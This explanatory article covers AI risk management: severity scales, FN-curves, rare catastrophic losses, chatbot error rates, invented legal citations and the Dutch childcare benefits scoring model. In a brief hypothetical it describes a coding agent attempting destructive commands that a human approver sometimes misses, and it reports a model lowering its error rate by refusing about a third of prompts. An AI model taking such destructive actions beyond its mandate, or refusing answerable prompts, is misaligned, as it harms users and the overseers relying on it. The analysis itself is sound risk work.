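# Managing the risks of AI from minor accidents to catastrophes

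## Risk, severity and why size changes the method

AI risk management means working out what harm artificial intelligence systems can do, deciding how much of that harm is acceptable, and reducing the rest. The harms range widely in size. A chatbot that gets a company's refund rule wrong may cost one customer a few hundred dollars. A software fault in a driverless taxi can kill a pedestrian. Researchers and governments also worry about events that have not yet happened but could kill thousands or millions, such as an epidemic started by someone who designed the pathogen with an AI system's help.

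Many of these harms can come from a single product. A general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task, may answer customers' questions in one company and write and run computer code in another. Engineers and regulators developed the methods for managing risk before such models existed, for use in chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft. Some of those regulators came to treat one accident that kills a hundred people differently from a hundred accidents that kill one person each.

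### What a risk consists of

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which many international product safety standards build on, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Severity means the size of the harm if it happens, measured in deaths, injuries, money or another stated measure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presents this definition alongside one from 1981 by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who broke risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be?

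AI developers often publish scores from tests of what a model can do, such as how many simulated computer networks it can break into. Touzet and colleagues point out that such a score measures a source of risk but leaves out who would use the ability, against whom, and how harm would follow. A model that breaks into most of its test networks poses a very different risk if anybody can rent it than if only ten vetted employees can. To estimate the risk, someone has to write down the chain of events that ends with an injured person or an emptied bank account, then estimate how likely that chain is and how much damage it would do.

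A competing standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including gains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content, because Guide 51 is about harm to people. A company that assesses risk to its own objectives can record the early release of a poorly tested model as an opportunity, whereas under Guide 51 only the harm counts, whoever suffers it.

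The work itself has five steps in the account of Ziosi and colleagues:

1. In planning, an organisation fixes what it is assessing, for which uses, and how much risk it will accept.
2. In identification, it looks for sources of harm and for the events through which they could act.
3. In analysis, it gathers evidence and estimates the likelihood and the consequences of each event.
4. In evaluation, it compares those estimates with the criteria from the first step and decides whether to accept the risk.
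5. In mitigation, it reduces the risk until the result meets the criteria.

The order of the steps matters more than their names. If an organisation waits for the risk estimate before deciding how much risk is acceptable, it can usually conclude that the estimated risk is acceptable.

### A five-level scale

Comparing a privacy breach with a plane crash takes a common scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave one to the 272 experts whom they asked about AI risks in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's reasons and revise. The scale has five levels and covers ten areas of harm, from physical injury to democratic norms. The anchors for physical harm and money are these:

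| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

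Some oddities in the table affect how to read estimates based on it. Level 3 uses the word "casualties", which ordinarily includes the injured, so an accident that maims forty people and kills nobody could go at level 2 or level 3. Level 4 runs from about a hundred casualties to a million deaths, so a bad train crash and a war can fall at the same level. A loss of $50 billion has no level because Saeri and colleagues raised the floor of level 5 to $100 billion without raising the ceiling of level 4. They explain that they raised the floor after finding in pilot tests that some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year.

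The ratio between the two columns also changes with severity. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, while level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 a death. An expert who thinks about money will therefore rate an event "catastrophic" sooner than one who thinks about lives. Saeri and colleagues concede that their anchors may not be equivalent across areas. They say a permanent authoritarian regime, for example, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

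Other writers put the cut-off somewhere else entirely. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. Two people can both give a 5 percent chance of "AI catastrophe" and mean events that differ in size several hundredfold. (Legal definitions differ again.)

### Two risks with the same expected loss

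The obvious way to compare risks is by expected loss, which is the probability of each possible event times the size of its loss, summed over the events. The glossary of the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* gives the same product for industrial accidents, with frequency in place of probability. The result is a yearly average, which is enough for many purposes.

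An AI system might make 10,000 errors a year, each costing somebody $1,000. Another might have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a loss of $100 billion, the minimum for level 5.

10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million a year

1/10,000 × $100 billion = $10 million a year

The two risks have the same expected loss, so a manager who looked only at that would spend the same on preventing either. They differ in almost every other way, including what people can learn from experience.

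If the 10,000 errors a year occur independently, the yearly count will nearly always fall within 200 or so of its average, so a single year of complaints gives the rate to within about 2 percent. For the second risk, there is a 99 percent chance that a century of records will contain no event. Ten clean years look much the same whether the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, but a ten-year record would still be clean nine times out of ten. Ruling out a chance above 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 years without an event. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 account of how the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes decisions as a safety regulator, warns that a lack of evidence of risk is not evidence that the risk is absent, though a long and thorough search that finds nothing may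 be indicative.

A company can budget for the first risk, because the yearly total would typically stray from $10 million by only about $100,000. It can include that amount in its prices and compensate whoever is harmed. If it saved $10 million a year for the second risk, it would need 10,000 years to reach $100 billion. In practice it would go bankrupt and leave most of the loss with the victims. The limit on what it can lose also gives it too little reason to prevent the harm. If a company owns $1 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so for its owners the second risk has an expected loss of $100,000 a year, one hundredth of the true figure. Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause.

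The last difference is how much chance the operator has to correct course. After a month, the first system has made about 830 errors. Its operator can look for a pattern, fix the fault and prevent most of the nine thousand or so errors expected in the rest of the year. Under the second risk, the first clear observation may be the loss itself. Operators of dangerous plants partly address this problem by studying precursors, which are events that did limited damage but involved some of the steps that lead to a much larger harm. However, a loss may occur without precursors, or people may fail to recognise them.

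Some harms leave more room for correction than others. A $100 billion loss would ruin the company, but regulators and competitors would survive to learn from it. Grey and Segerie distinguish between catastrophes, which humanity can recover from in time, and existential disasters such as extinction, which it cannot. They argue that prevention has to come first for existential disasters because there would be no second chance.

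The comparison assumes that the small errors happen separately, but in software they can happen together. A faulty update could produce a year's errors in an afternoon. Engineers use the term correlated failure for many failures at once from a shared cause. It can turn a small, well-understood risk into a large, poorly understood one without changing the average.

### Limits that depend on the number of deaths

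Safety regulators faced the same problem with deaths, and some of them addressed it numerically. They distinguish the risk to an individual from the risk to society. *Safety Standards*, a teaching text from the Dutch technical university TU Delft, gives the example of a car model whose technical failures kill one person a year for every 100,000 cars on the road. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, that means 0.01 deaths a year, and hardly anyone will notice. If it sells 10 million, that means 100 deaths a year, which may well cause public outrage even though no driver is in more danger than before.

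For individuals, HSE suggests a maximum risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and regards anything below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Limits on individual risk do not account for a single accident that kills many people, so HSE added a separate criterion. For any one major industrial activity, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites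 and may not suit other disasters, such as a burst dam or a crush in a football stadium.

Regulators who have a criterion for 50 deaths must also decide what to allow for 10 or 1,000. They use an FN-curve, a graph with a number of deaths N on the horizontal axis and F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more, on the vertical axis. Both axes go up in powers of ten. The limit is a downward-sloping line, which is steeper the more weight the regulator gives to large accidents over small ones. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn by the agency, drew a line with a slope of −1 through the 50-death point. The line's equation is F = 0.01/N, so the allowed frequency falls to one tenth when the number of deaths is ten times higher.

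The Dutch guideline for group risk is steeper. It started as a rule for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, and the authorities later extended it to other hazardous sites. Each installation may have accidents with N or more deaths at a frequency of at most 10⁻³/N² a year. For 10 deaths that is 0.001/100, or 1 in 100,000. The rest follow in the same way:

| Deaths (N or more) | UK line, 0.01/N a year | Dutch guideline, 0.001/N² a year |
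|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch figure is a hundred times stricter than the British one at 10 deaths and ten thousand times stricter at 1,000. If a plant sat exactly on the UK line at every size of accident, accidents with 10 to 100 deaths would kill about 0.023 people a year on average, and accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths would kill the same number, as would those in any other tenfold band. On the Dutch line, the first band would contribute about 0.00018 deaths a year and the second a tenth of that. A slope of −1 therefore comes close to counting every death the same, while a slope of −2 gives more weight to a death in a large accident.

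Nuclear regulators do something similar without using death counts. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that the American limits are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large radioactive release. The limit for the worse event is a hundred times stricter. The government agency sets these limits, and the reactor operator has to prove that its plant meets them.

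None of these lines extends safely to the largest harms people discuss for AI. Under the Dutch formula, the permitted frequency for an event that kills a million people is once in 10¹⁵ years, far longer than the age of the universe. No test or operating record could show that a system meets that limit.

### Should a large accident count for more than its deaths?

One reason to give catastrophes extra weight is how people react to them. The potential for catastrophe strongly influences how much the public fears a hazard, and a disaster can destroy trust in an industry and its regulator in a way that scattered deaths do not. HSE accepts public aversion as a legitimate consideration. At the time, it valued preventing one death at about £1 million in cost-benefit analysis and considered higher values appropriate for risks that people appear to be especially averse to. There are also material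 reasons for the extra weight. A city's hospitals can treat ten burn victims in a night but not a thousand, and losing a tenth of its members does a community more than ten times as much harm as losing a hundredth.

One objection to giving large accidents extra weight is that each victim loses one life, however many others die the same day. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety measures. The first prevents small accidents that kill three people a year, one at a time. The second removes a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100, which is one death a year on average. If the government weights each accident by the square of its deaths, as the Dutch slope roughly does, the first measure scores 3 and the second scores 0.01 × 10,000, or 100. The government therefore chooses the second, and on average two more people die each year than if it had chosen the first. According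 to the withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, researchers had questioned formulas that give large accidents extra weight, so HSE preferred inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths.

The Dutch have used both approaches. Their limits for industrial sites give extra weight to accidents that kill many people. But the thesis *How safe is safe enough?* observes that officials give every death the same weight in the cost-benefit analysis of the country's flood defences, even though one breach can drown thousands. In *Societal risk criteria*, the consultancy Risktec questions the merits of the Dutch industrial rule because it finds the rule so restrictive.

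The objection is sound if the expected number of deaths is known. For a chemical tank it roughly is, because the estimate rests on decades of leaks and fires. The two $10 million risks show what happens when it is not. Even someone who values every death equally has reason to be stricter about the large, rare loss. Its estimated probability may be wrong by a factor of a hundred without anything in the record revealing the mistake, and neither compensation nor correction will be possible afterwards. HSE requires more stringent measures as uncertainty about a hazard grows, particularly where the harm would be irreversible. For AI, where the probabilities are mostly guesses, this is a better argument for strictness than public dread, and it does not depend on giving some deaths more weight than others.

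### Opacity and variety

Two features of AI make the probabilities harder to estimate than they are for a chemical tank. The first is opacity, which means that developers, users and inspectors cannot tell from a system's internals why it acts as it does or when it will fail. If a web search engine puts a strange page at the top of its results, its developers can trace the ranking through the code to the component responsible. If a chatbot adds up an invoice correctly ninety-nine times and gets it wrong the hundredth, its developers can repeat the question and vary the wording, but they cannot find the faulty line in the model because there isn't one. Touzet and colleagues trace this to the way developers make such models, which is to fit them to data with an automatic procedure rather than assemble them from parts that a person designed and can interpret one by one.

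Variety means the differences between AI systems, versions, settings and uses that limit how far evidence from one applies to another. A retailer may run a model in a chat window where it can only produce text, while a software firm lets the same model delete files. A year without accidents at the retailer is weak evidence that the software firm's use is safe. Ziosi and colleagues note that what these systems can do depends on context, the wording of instructions, the tools attached to them and the other systems they interact with, which is one reason methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

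Nobody can watch one system for 30,000 years, but an airline regulator can collect that much experience faster by watching thousands of similar aircraft. Adding up their operating time is valid only if the aircraft are alike and fail independently. The method is therefore invalid for AI systems that differ from one another, and also for identical copies of one model, which don't fail independently.

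### Why the analysis of parts breaks down

Engineers can also estimate the chance of a failure they have never seen by considering how each part of a machine could fail, which is called failure mode and effects analysis. For a pump, they list the seal, the bearing, the motor and the impeller. For each part, they write down how it can fail (the seal leaks, the bearing seizes), what that would do to the pump and the plant, and how often it happens, using records of thousands of similar parts. A relay, an electrically operated switch, is even simpler, because little can go wrong except its contacts sticking open or welding shut.

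The method works because a designer gave each part a job, so anyone can tell when it fails, and because the part behaves much the same from one machine to the next. Failure rates can then be combined with simple arithmetic. If either of two relays can cut the power, and each fails once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together once in a million demands, provided no single cause disables both.

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and most other current AI, also has parts. These are numbers called weights, often billions of them, which the training procedure adjusts little by little until the program's outputs fit the data. No designer gives any weight a specific function, so an engineer could not list the ways in which a particular weight might fail. Weights also do not wear out or break. When a model invents a court case, the network has normally done its arithmetic correctly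 and produced the invented case as the result, so checking each weight would reveal no fault.

Two relays are much safer than one because, if they fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. That calculation also doesn't work for two copies of one AI model. Given the same question, they tend to make the same mistake, so the chance that both are wrong stays close to the chance that one is. An engineer can use a new part number on a pump to identify which records to discard, but a developer has no list of which earlier test results still hold after further training, which may change millions of weights at once. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained networks, and some hope to identify parts with recognisable functions, but Touzet and colleagues judge the results so far to be limited.

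They argue that older methods such as failure mode analysis can still be adapted to advanced AI. One way to try this is to treat the whole model as one part of a larger system. Suppose a coding agent attempts a destructive command in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and the person who must approve its commands misses 1 in 100 of these. A destructive command then gets through in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, which is the kind of calculation engineers are used to. But the first figure comes from testing the model from outside, so it applies only to the version, tools and instructions tested. If the company replaces the human approver with a second copy of the model, the two failures may no longer be independent, and destructive commands could get through in as many as 1 in 1,000 tasks.

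## Wrong answers from chatbots

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling after a death in the immediate family. According to a chatbot on the site, customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for the refund within a week, but Air Canada's staff then said the airline does not reduce fares after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled on the small-claims dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

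Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, and it counted the chatbot among them. It added that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, and it relied on contract terms that it never filed. The tribunal member called the first argument "a remarkable submission". A chatbot is part of the airline's website, he wrote, and the airline is responsible for everything there. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He found negligent misrepresentation, which means that a seller carelessly gave a customer misleading information and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 with interest and fees. (On the tribunal's own figures the damages should have been C$20 higher, because two of its sums are out by C$10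 each.)

This loss is negligible on the five-level scale of Saeri and colleagues. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was, and the tribunal mentioned no testing of the chatbot's answers in its decision. After Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot, an employee admitted the "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the company could update the chatbot. Moffatt refused a C$200 coupon and waited fifteen months for a ruling.

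### Invented citations in court

Chatbots built on language models sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and dates, and people cite them in court filings. Anyone with access to a legal database can show that a case doesn't exist, so these errors are unusually well documented. The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody relied on material an AI system had made up. His list includes a few decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI, and it leaves out fake citations that no judge wrote about.

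The list had reached 2,334 cases when Robert interviewed the researcher who keeps it in November 2026 for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, but some of it may disappear as he finds more decisions. The list had 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by date of decision, about 944 of the cases now on the list date from before 2026, so more than 200 of them were added later. A separate database for Canada shows no fall. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 104 Canadian decisions in 2025 and 146 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

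Most of these errors led to light penalties or none. In Canada, 42 percent of the decisions ended in a warning and 35 percent in no recorded sanction. For American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, calculated a median of $3,000 among those with a sum of money listed. The largest sum was $110,204.38, in an Oregon case with orders in December 2025 and March 2026.

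Some sanctions were much more severe than a fine. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. According to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he filed more false citations after the court challenged him, and in February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October the judge awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who reported the problem. The following month the president of the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants there for two years.

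### Estimating an error rate from a sample

These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. A company that runs its own chatbot can more easily estimate its error rate, because it can keep every answer and check some of them.

Suppose it draws 1,000 answers at random, has a competent employee compare each with the company's actual rules, and finds 20 wrong. The estimated error rate is 2 percent. Another 1,000 answers would probably give a slightly different number, and the standard error measures how much such estimates vary:

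√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points

Extending about two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 2.9 percent. The Wilson interval, which works better for small percentages, runs from 1.3 to 3.1 percent. For a chatbot that gives a million answers a year, the Wilson interval corresponds to between 13,000 and 31,000 wrong answers. A sample four times as large would make the interval about half as wide.

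The same sample is almost useless for detecting an error that occurs once in a million answers, because the chance that 1,000 answers include even one such error is about 0.1 percent. If the employee finds none, the company can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent, which is 3,000 times one in a million. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the employee would have to check about three million answers and find no errors of this kind, which would cost $4.5 million at $1.50 an answer. A chatbot that gives ten million answers a year would make this error about ten times a year, which is tolerable if each error costs a customer $50 but not if it kills a customer.

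Sampling can also check an automatic detector. *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), an article on the Polish site Spider's Web, describes a study led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, whose team ran software over 21.6 million references in scientific papers. The software flagged 1,135 as suspicious. Two experts examined a random 400 of those and confirmed that 85.8 percent were fictitious, which suggests that about 970 of the 1,135 were fake. The experts sampled only flagged references, so their check measures how often the software raised a false alarm but not how many fakes it missed.

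### Error rates of recent models

Published tests give very different rates depending on what the researchers ask. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models name software packages that do not exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers download, and a criminal can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. With about 40,000 answers from each model, the shares of invented names ran from 3.63 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had 3.59 percent, so on this task the best of the five was no better than a model from 2024. (More capable models than these five were on sale by late 2026.)

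The error rate also depends on what is counted. When the researchers counted answers instead of package names, GPT-5.4-mini went from the highest error rate to the lowest, 2.15 percent, mainly because it had refused almost a third of the prompts. A developer can therefore lower a model's error rate by making it answer fewer prompts.

Other tests are designed to expose weak spots. *HalluScore* (2026) asked models questions in Arabic, many of which had confusing wording or a false premise, such as asking why something happened that never did. Claude Sonnet made factual errors on 35.79 percent of the questions, and three other models did so on more than 80 percent. Plain knowledge questions caused the fewest errors. Developers can use these figures to see where a model is weak, but the figures would badly overstate how often an ordinary customer gets a wrong answer.

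Products made for professionals also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools that look up documents before answering. The products have changed since those tests, and there is some evidence that language models now invent sources less often. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a blog post, not peer reviewed, in which researchers tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 on prompts that had previously exposed 50 known quirks of language models. The newer models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist.

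Chatbots can produce more errors in total even when their error rate per answer falls. A Columbia study reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* found that one in 277 papers in the medical database PubMed contained invented references in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Topaz attributes the increase to more people using language models, including older ones.

### When human review pays

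Once a company has an error rate, it can work out whether to pay someone to read answers before they go out. Four numbers go into the decision:

- p, the share of answers that are wrong
- L, the average loss from a wrong answer that gets through
- c, the share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches
- R, the cost of reviewing one answer

Without review, the expected loss per answer is p × L. With review, the company pays R every time and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, so the cost is R + p × (1 − c) × L. Review is the cheaper choice when the second amount is below the first, and that simplifies to:

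p × c × L > R

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. With an error rate of 2 percent, a catch rate of 80 percent and a review cost of $1.50, an error that costs $50 gives 0.02 × 0.8 × $50 = $0.80. That is less than $1.50, so the company should let the answers go out and refund the customers it misleads. If an error costs $500, a review prevents $8 of loss on average and is well worth buying. For 1,000 answers the totals are:

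| | $50 per error | $500 per error |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Review of every answer | $1,700 | $3,500 |

The two options cost the same when an error costs $93.75. Because the true error rate may be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 percent, the break-even cost may be anywhere from about $60 to $144. Both decisions hold across that range, so a sample of 1,000 was large enough for them. If an error cost $100, the sample would be too small to show which option is cheaper.

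An average can hide a few very expensive errors. If 999 of 1,000 wrong answers cost $50 each and the other costs $100,000, the average loss is about $150, which makes reviewing answers worth the cost even though nearly every error is cheap. The calculation also treats errors as separate events, which is wrong when one cause produces the same bad decision thousands of times, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

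A harder problem is deciding whose loss to put into the formula. Suppose an error costs a customer $500, but only one customer in ten notices and demands the money. The company then pays an average of $50 per error. A review that costs $1.50 and prevents $8 of harm to customers would save the company only $0.80, so it skips the review. To cover the full loss, the company would need to find the other nine customers itself, for example by searching its stored answers for the same mistake and refunding everyone who received it. Leaving inexpensive errors unreviewed is reasonable only if the company corrects them and compensates its customers, who would otherwise bear the loss. The company can budget or insure for these claims.

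### Why reviewers miss fluent errors

The 80 percent catch rate in the example is an assumption, and real reviewers may do much worse. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. Preprint moderation and journal publication stopped only a fraction of such errors. Judges and arbitrators also miss invented citations. In two cases from Charlotin's list, a court annulled a Quebec arbitrator's award in April 2026 because it rested on authorities that did not exist, and Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order the next month in a case with invented citations.

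These records include only the errors that reviewers missed. Nobody counted the ones they caught, so the records can't be used to calculate a catch rate. A company can measure its own rate by slipping known wrong answers into the reviewers' queue. If they catch 80 of 100, the true rate probably lies between 71 and 87 percent. The rate is worth measuring because, if it were below 15 percent, the review in the example would cost more than it saved, even if each error cost $500.

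A reviewer cannot look for the mistake inside the model, because the model is opaque, and a false answer reads as fluently as a true one. The reviewer can instead check the answer against another source. In *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), a press release about that case, the European Court of Human Rights notes that a cursory check of its own database would have exposed many of the errors. Searching for a case by name is quick and finds nearly every invented one, but it does not show whether a real case supports the argument. The company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53 percent were invented citations, 26 percent were real cases wrongly described and 20 percent were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Somebody has to read the judgment to catch the wrong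 descriptions and false quotations.

Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. "I am certain" is more text from the same model, and it can be wrong in the same way. Testing these confidence labels requires collecting answers that the model labelled, say, 95 percent certain and counting the mistakes. If 150 in 1,000 are wrong instead of 50, the label understates the error rate by a factor of three. A company that sends only the "uncertain" answers to its reviewers would then leave many errors unreviewed. A second question in the same conversation is not an independent check. *HalluHard* (2026), a test with several rounds of questions, counted how many incorrect references from the first answer reappeared in later ones. Repeated AI review also failed to protect the lawyer in *Flycatcher*.

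### One model, many sizes of loss

The formula requires a figure for the loss per error, but for a general-purpose model that loss depends on how the answer is used. If a chatbot misplaces a decimal point and puts a hotel 1.5 kilometres from the station instead of 15, the traveller pays for a taxi. The same mistake in a drug dose gives a patient ten times the right amount or a tenth of it. Courtroom errors also vary in severity. The Canadian litigants who got off with a warning had mostly wasted a judge's time, but in a murder appeal described in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, ChatGPT had invented police testimony. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawyer who filed 23 fake citations and argued in his defence that 90 percent of his citations were accurate. That accuracy might be acceptable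 in a list of restaurants, but the court sanctioned him $5,000.

The evidence so far supports caution in medicine. The newsletter misaligned bits' *Bad For Your Health* quotes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, which concluded that none of the language models it tested was ready for direct patient care. If a wrong dose causes a loss of $1 million, the formula shows that a $1.50 review that catches 80 percent of errors is worth its cost even when only one answer in 530,000 is wrong. No affordable sample could show that errors are rarer than that. Review would still miss one dangerous answer in five, so a hospital has good reason to take doses from a pharmacy reference instead of having the model calculate them.

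Even a travel company's customers may ask its chatbot a medical question, such as whether it is safe to double the dose of a seasickness tablet before boarding a ferry. If one question in 10,000 is medical, a random sample of 1,000 answers will include no answers to medical questions about nine times in ten, and the 2 percent error rate will then describe only the questions about fares and luggage. The company has to write medical questions itself and test the chatbot on them separately, or set it to refuse such questions.

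## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its risk model

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for households with high incomes up to 96 percent for those with low incomes. The tax authority's benefits department pays the money in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents sometimes have to return some of it. During the 2010s the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay everything they had received. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines one part of this scandal, a computer model that the department used from 2013 to choose which applications its employees should check.

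### How the model scored applications

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model in detail. The department trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard that assigned points to each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each month the department ran new applications and changes through the scorecard to get a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher its score.

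One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and the indicator did not distinguish between other nationalities. On the May 2018 scorecard, it was worth either 8 points or −1. The department's director told the regulator that lacking Dutch nationality raised the score, but that only a combination of indicators could produce a high score.

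Applications with low scores went through automatically, and employees checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One employee said they checked the top 100, while the department said that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that. A check could delay the payment, and employees often asked the parents for documents. If the documents were in order, the department released the money with any arrears. Employees could not see which indicators had produced the score.

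The director said the purpose was to catch mistakes before the money went out, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year. That was a reasonable aim for a benefit paid in advance, but the score estimated only how likely an application was to be incorrect, not what a check or a repayment demand would do to the family. Amnesty International found that the tax authority had not assessed the model's risks to human rights before using it, so nobody had estimated the risk to families or judged it acceptable.

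### The harm in numbers

Amnesty International reported that by mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Repayment demands easily ran to tens of thousands of euros per family. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage, and some parents became ill or divorced.

A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 under the title *Ongekend onrecht*, or "unprecedented injustice" (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020). The whole cabinet resigned the following month. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that the data protection regulator later fined the finance minister, as head of the tax authority, €2.75 million. That is about €65 for each parent who had come forward by mid-2021.

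The government had promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, but disagreements between agencies and changing political demands slowed the payments. In 2021 Amnesty expected some parents to wait years. Money also could not undo all of the harm. *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025) described lasting effects on children whom the authorities had removed from affected families, including damaged relationships with their parents.

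### What the law and the hunt for fraud did

Much of the financial damage came from how the tax authority applied the benefits law. Amnesty International reports that officials could reclaim all previous benefits and stop future ones if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if parents paid their own share late or only in part.

Suppose a low-income family has childcare costs of €12,000 in a year. The state pays 96 percent, or €11,520, and the parents owe the remaining €480. If they pay only €380, the tax authority could reclaim the full €11,520, 115 times the €100 shortfall. A richer family with the same bill would receive about €4,000, so the same mistake would cost it about a third as much.

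Officials could also label the parents as fraudsters, however small the error. If parents with that label had to repay more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking whether it was true. These parents could not repay in instalments. The family in the example would have had to repay €11,520 at once.

Political pressure made officials look harder for fraud. The government had made fighting it more of a priority since 2011, and the pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The tax authority then had to show that its new detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs. Amnesty argues that this requirement rewarded officials for seizing money whether or not the accusations were true.

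According to the Dutch tax news site Nextens, the inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* blamed the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority. The inquiry concluded that for years the parents hadn't stood a chance. Parliament then ordered a second inquiry because the first had established what happened but not why. The second report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law") by the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, covers the government's whole approach to fraud.

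### What the model added

The tax authority used the model to select only some of the victims. A special team investigated organised fraud, often starting with a tip about a childcare provider and then examining the parents who used it. The authority told the data protection regulator that this team sometimes looked up risk scores to supplement a tip but did not use the model to select its cases.

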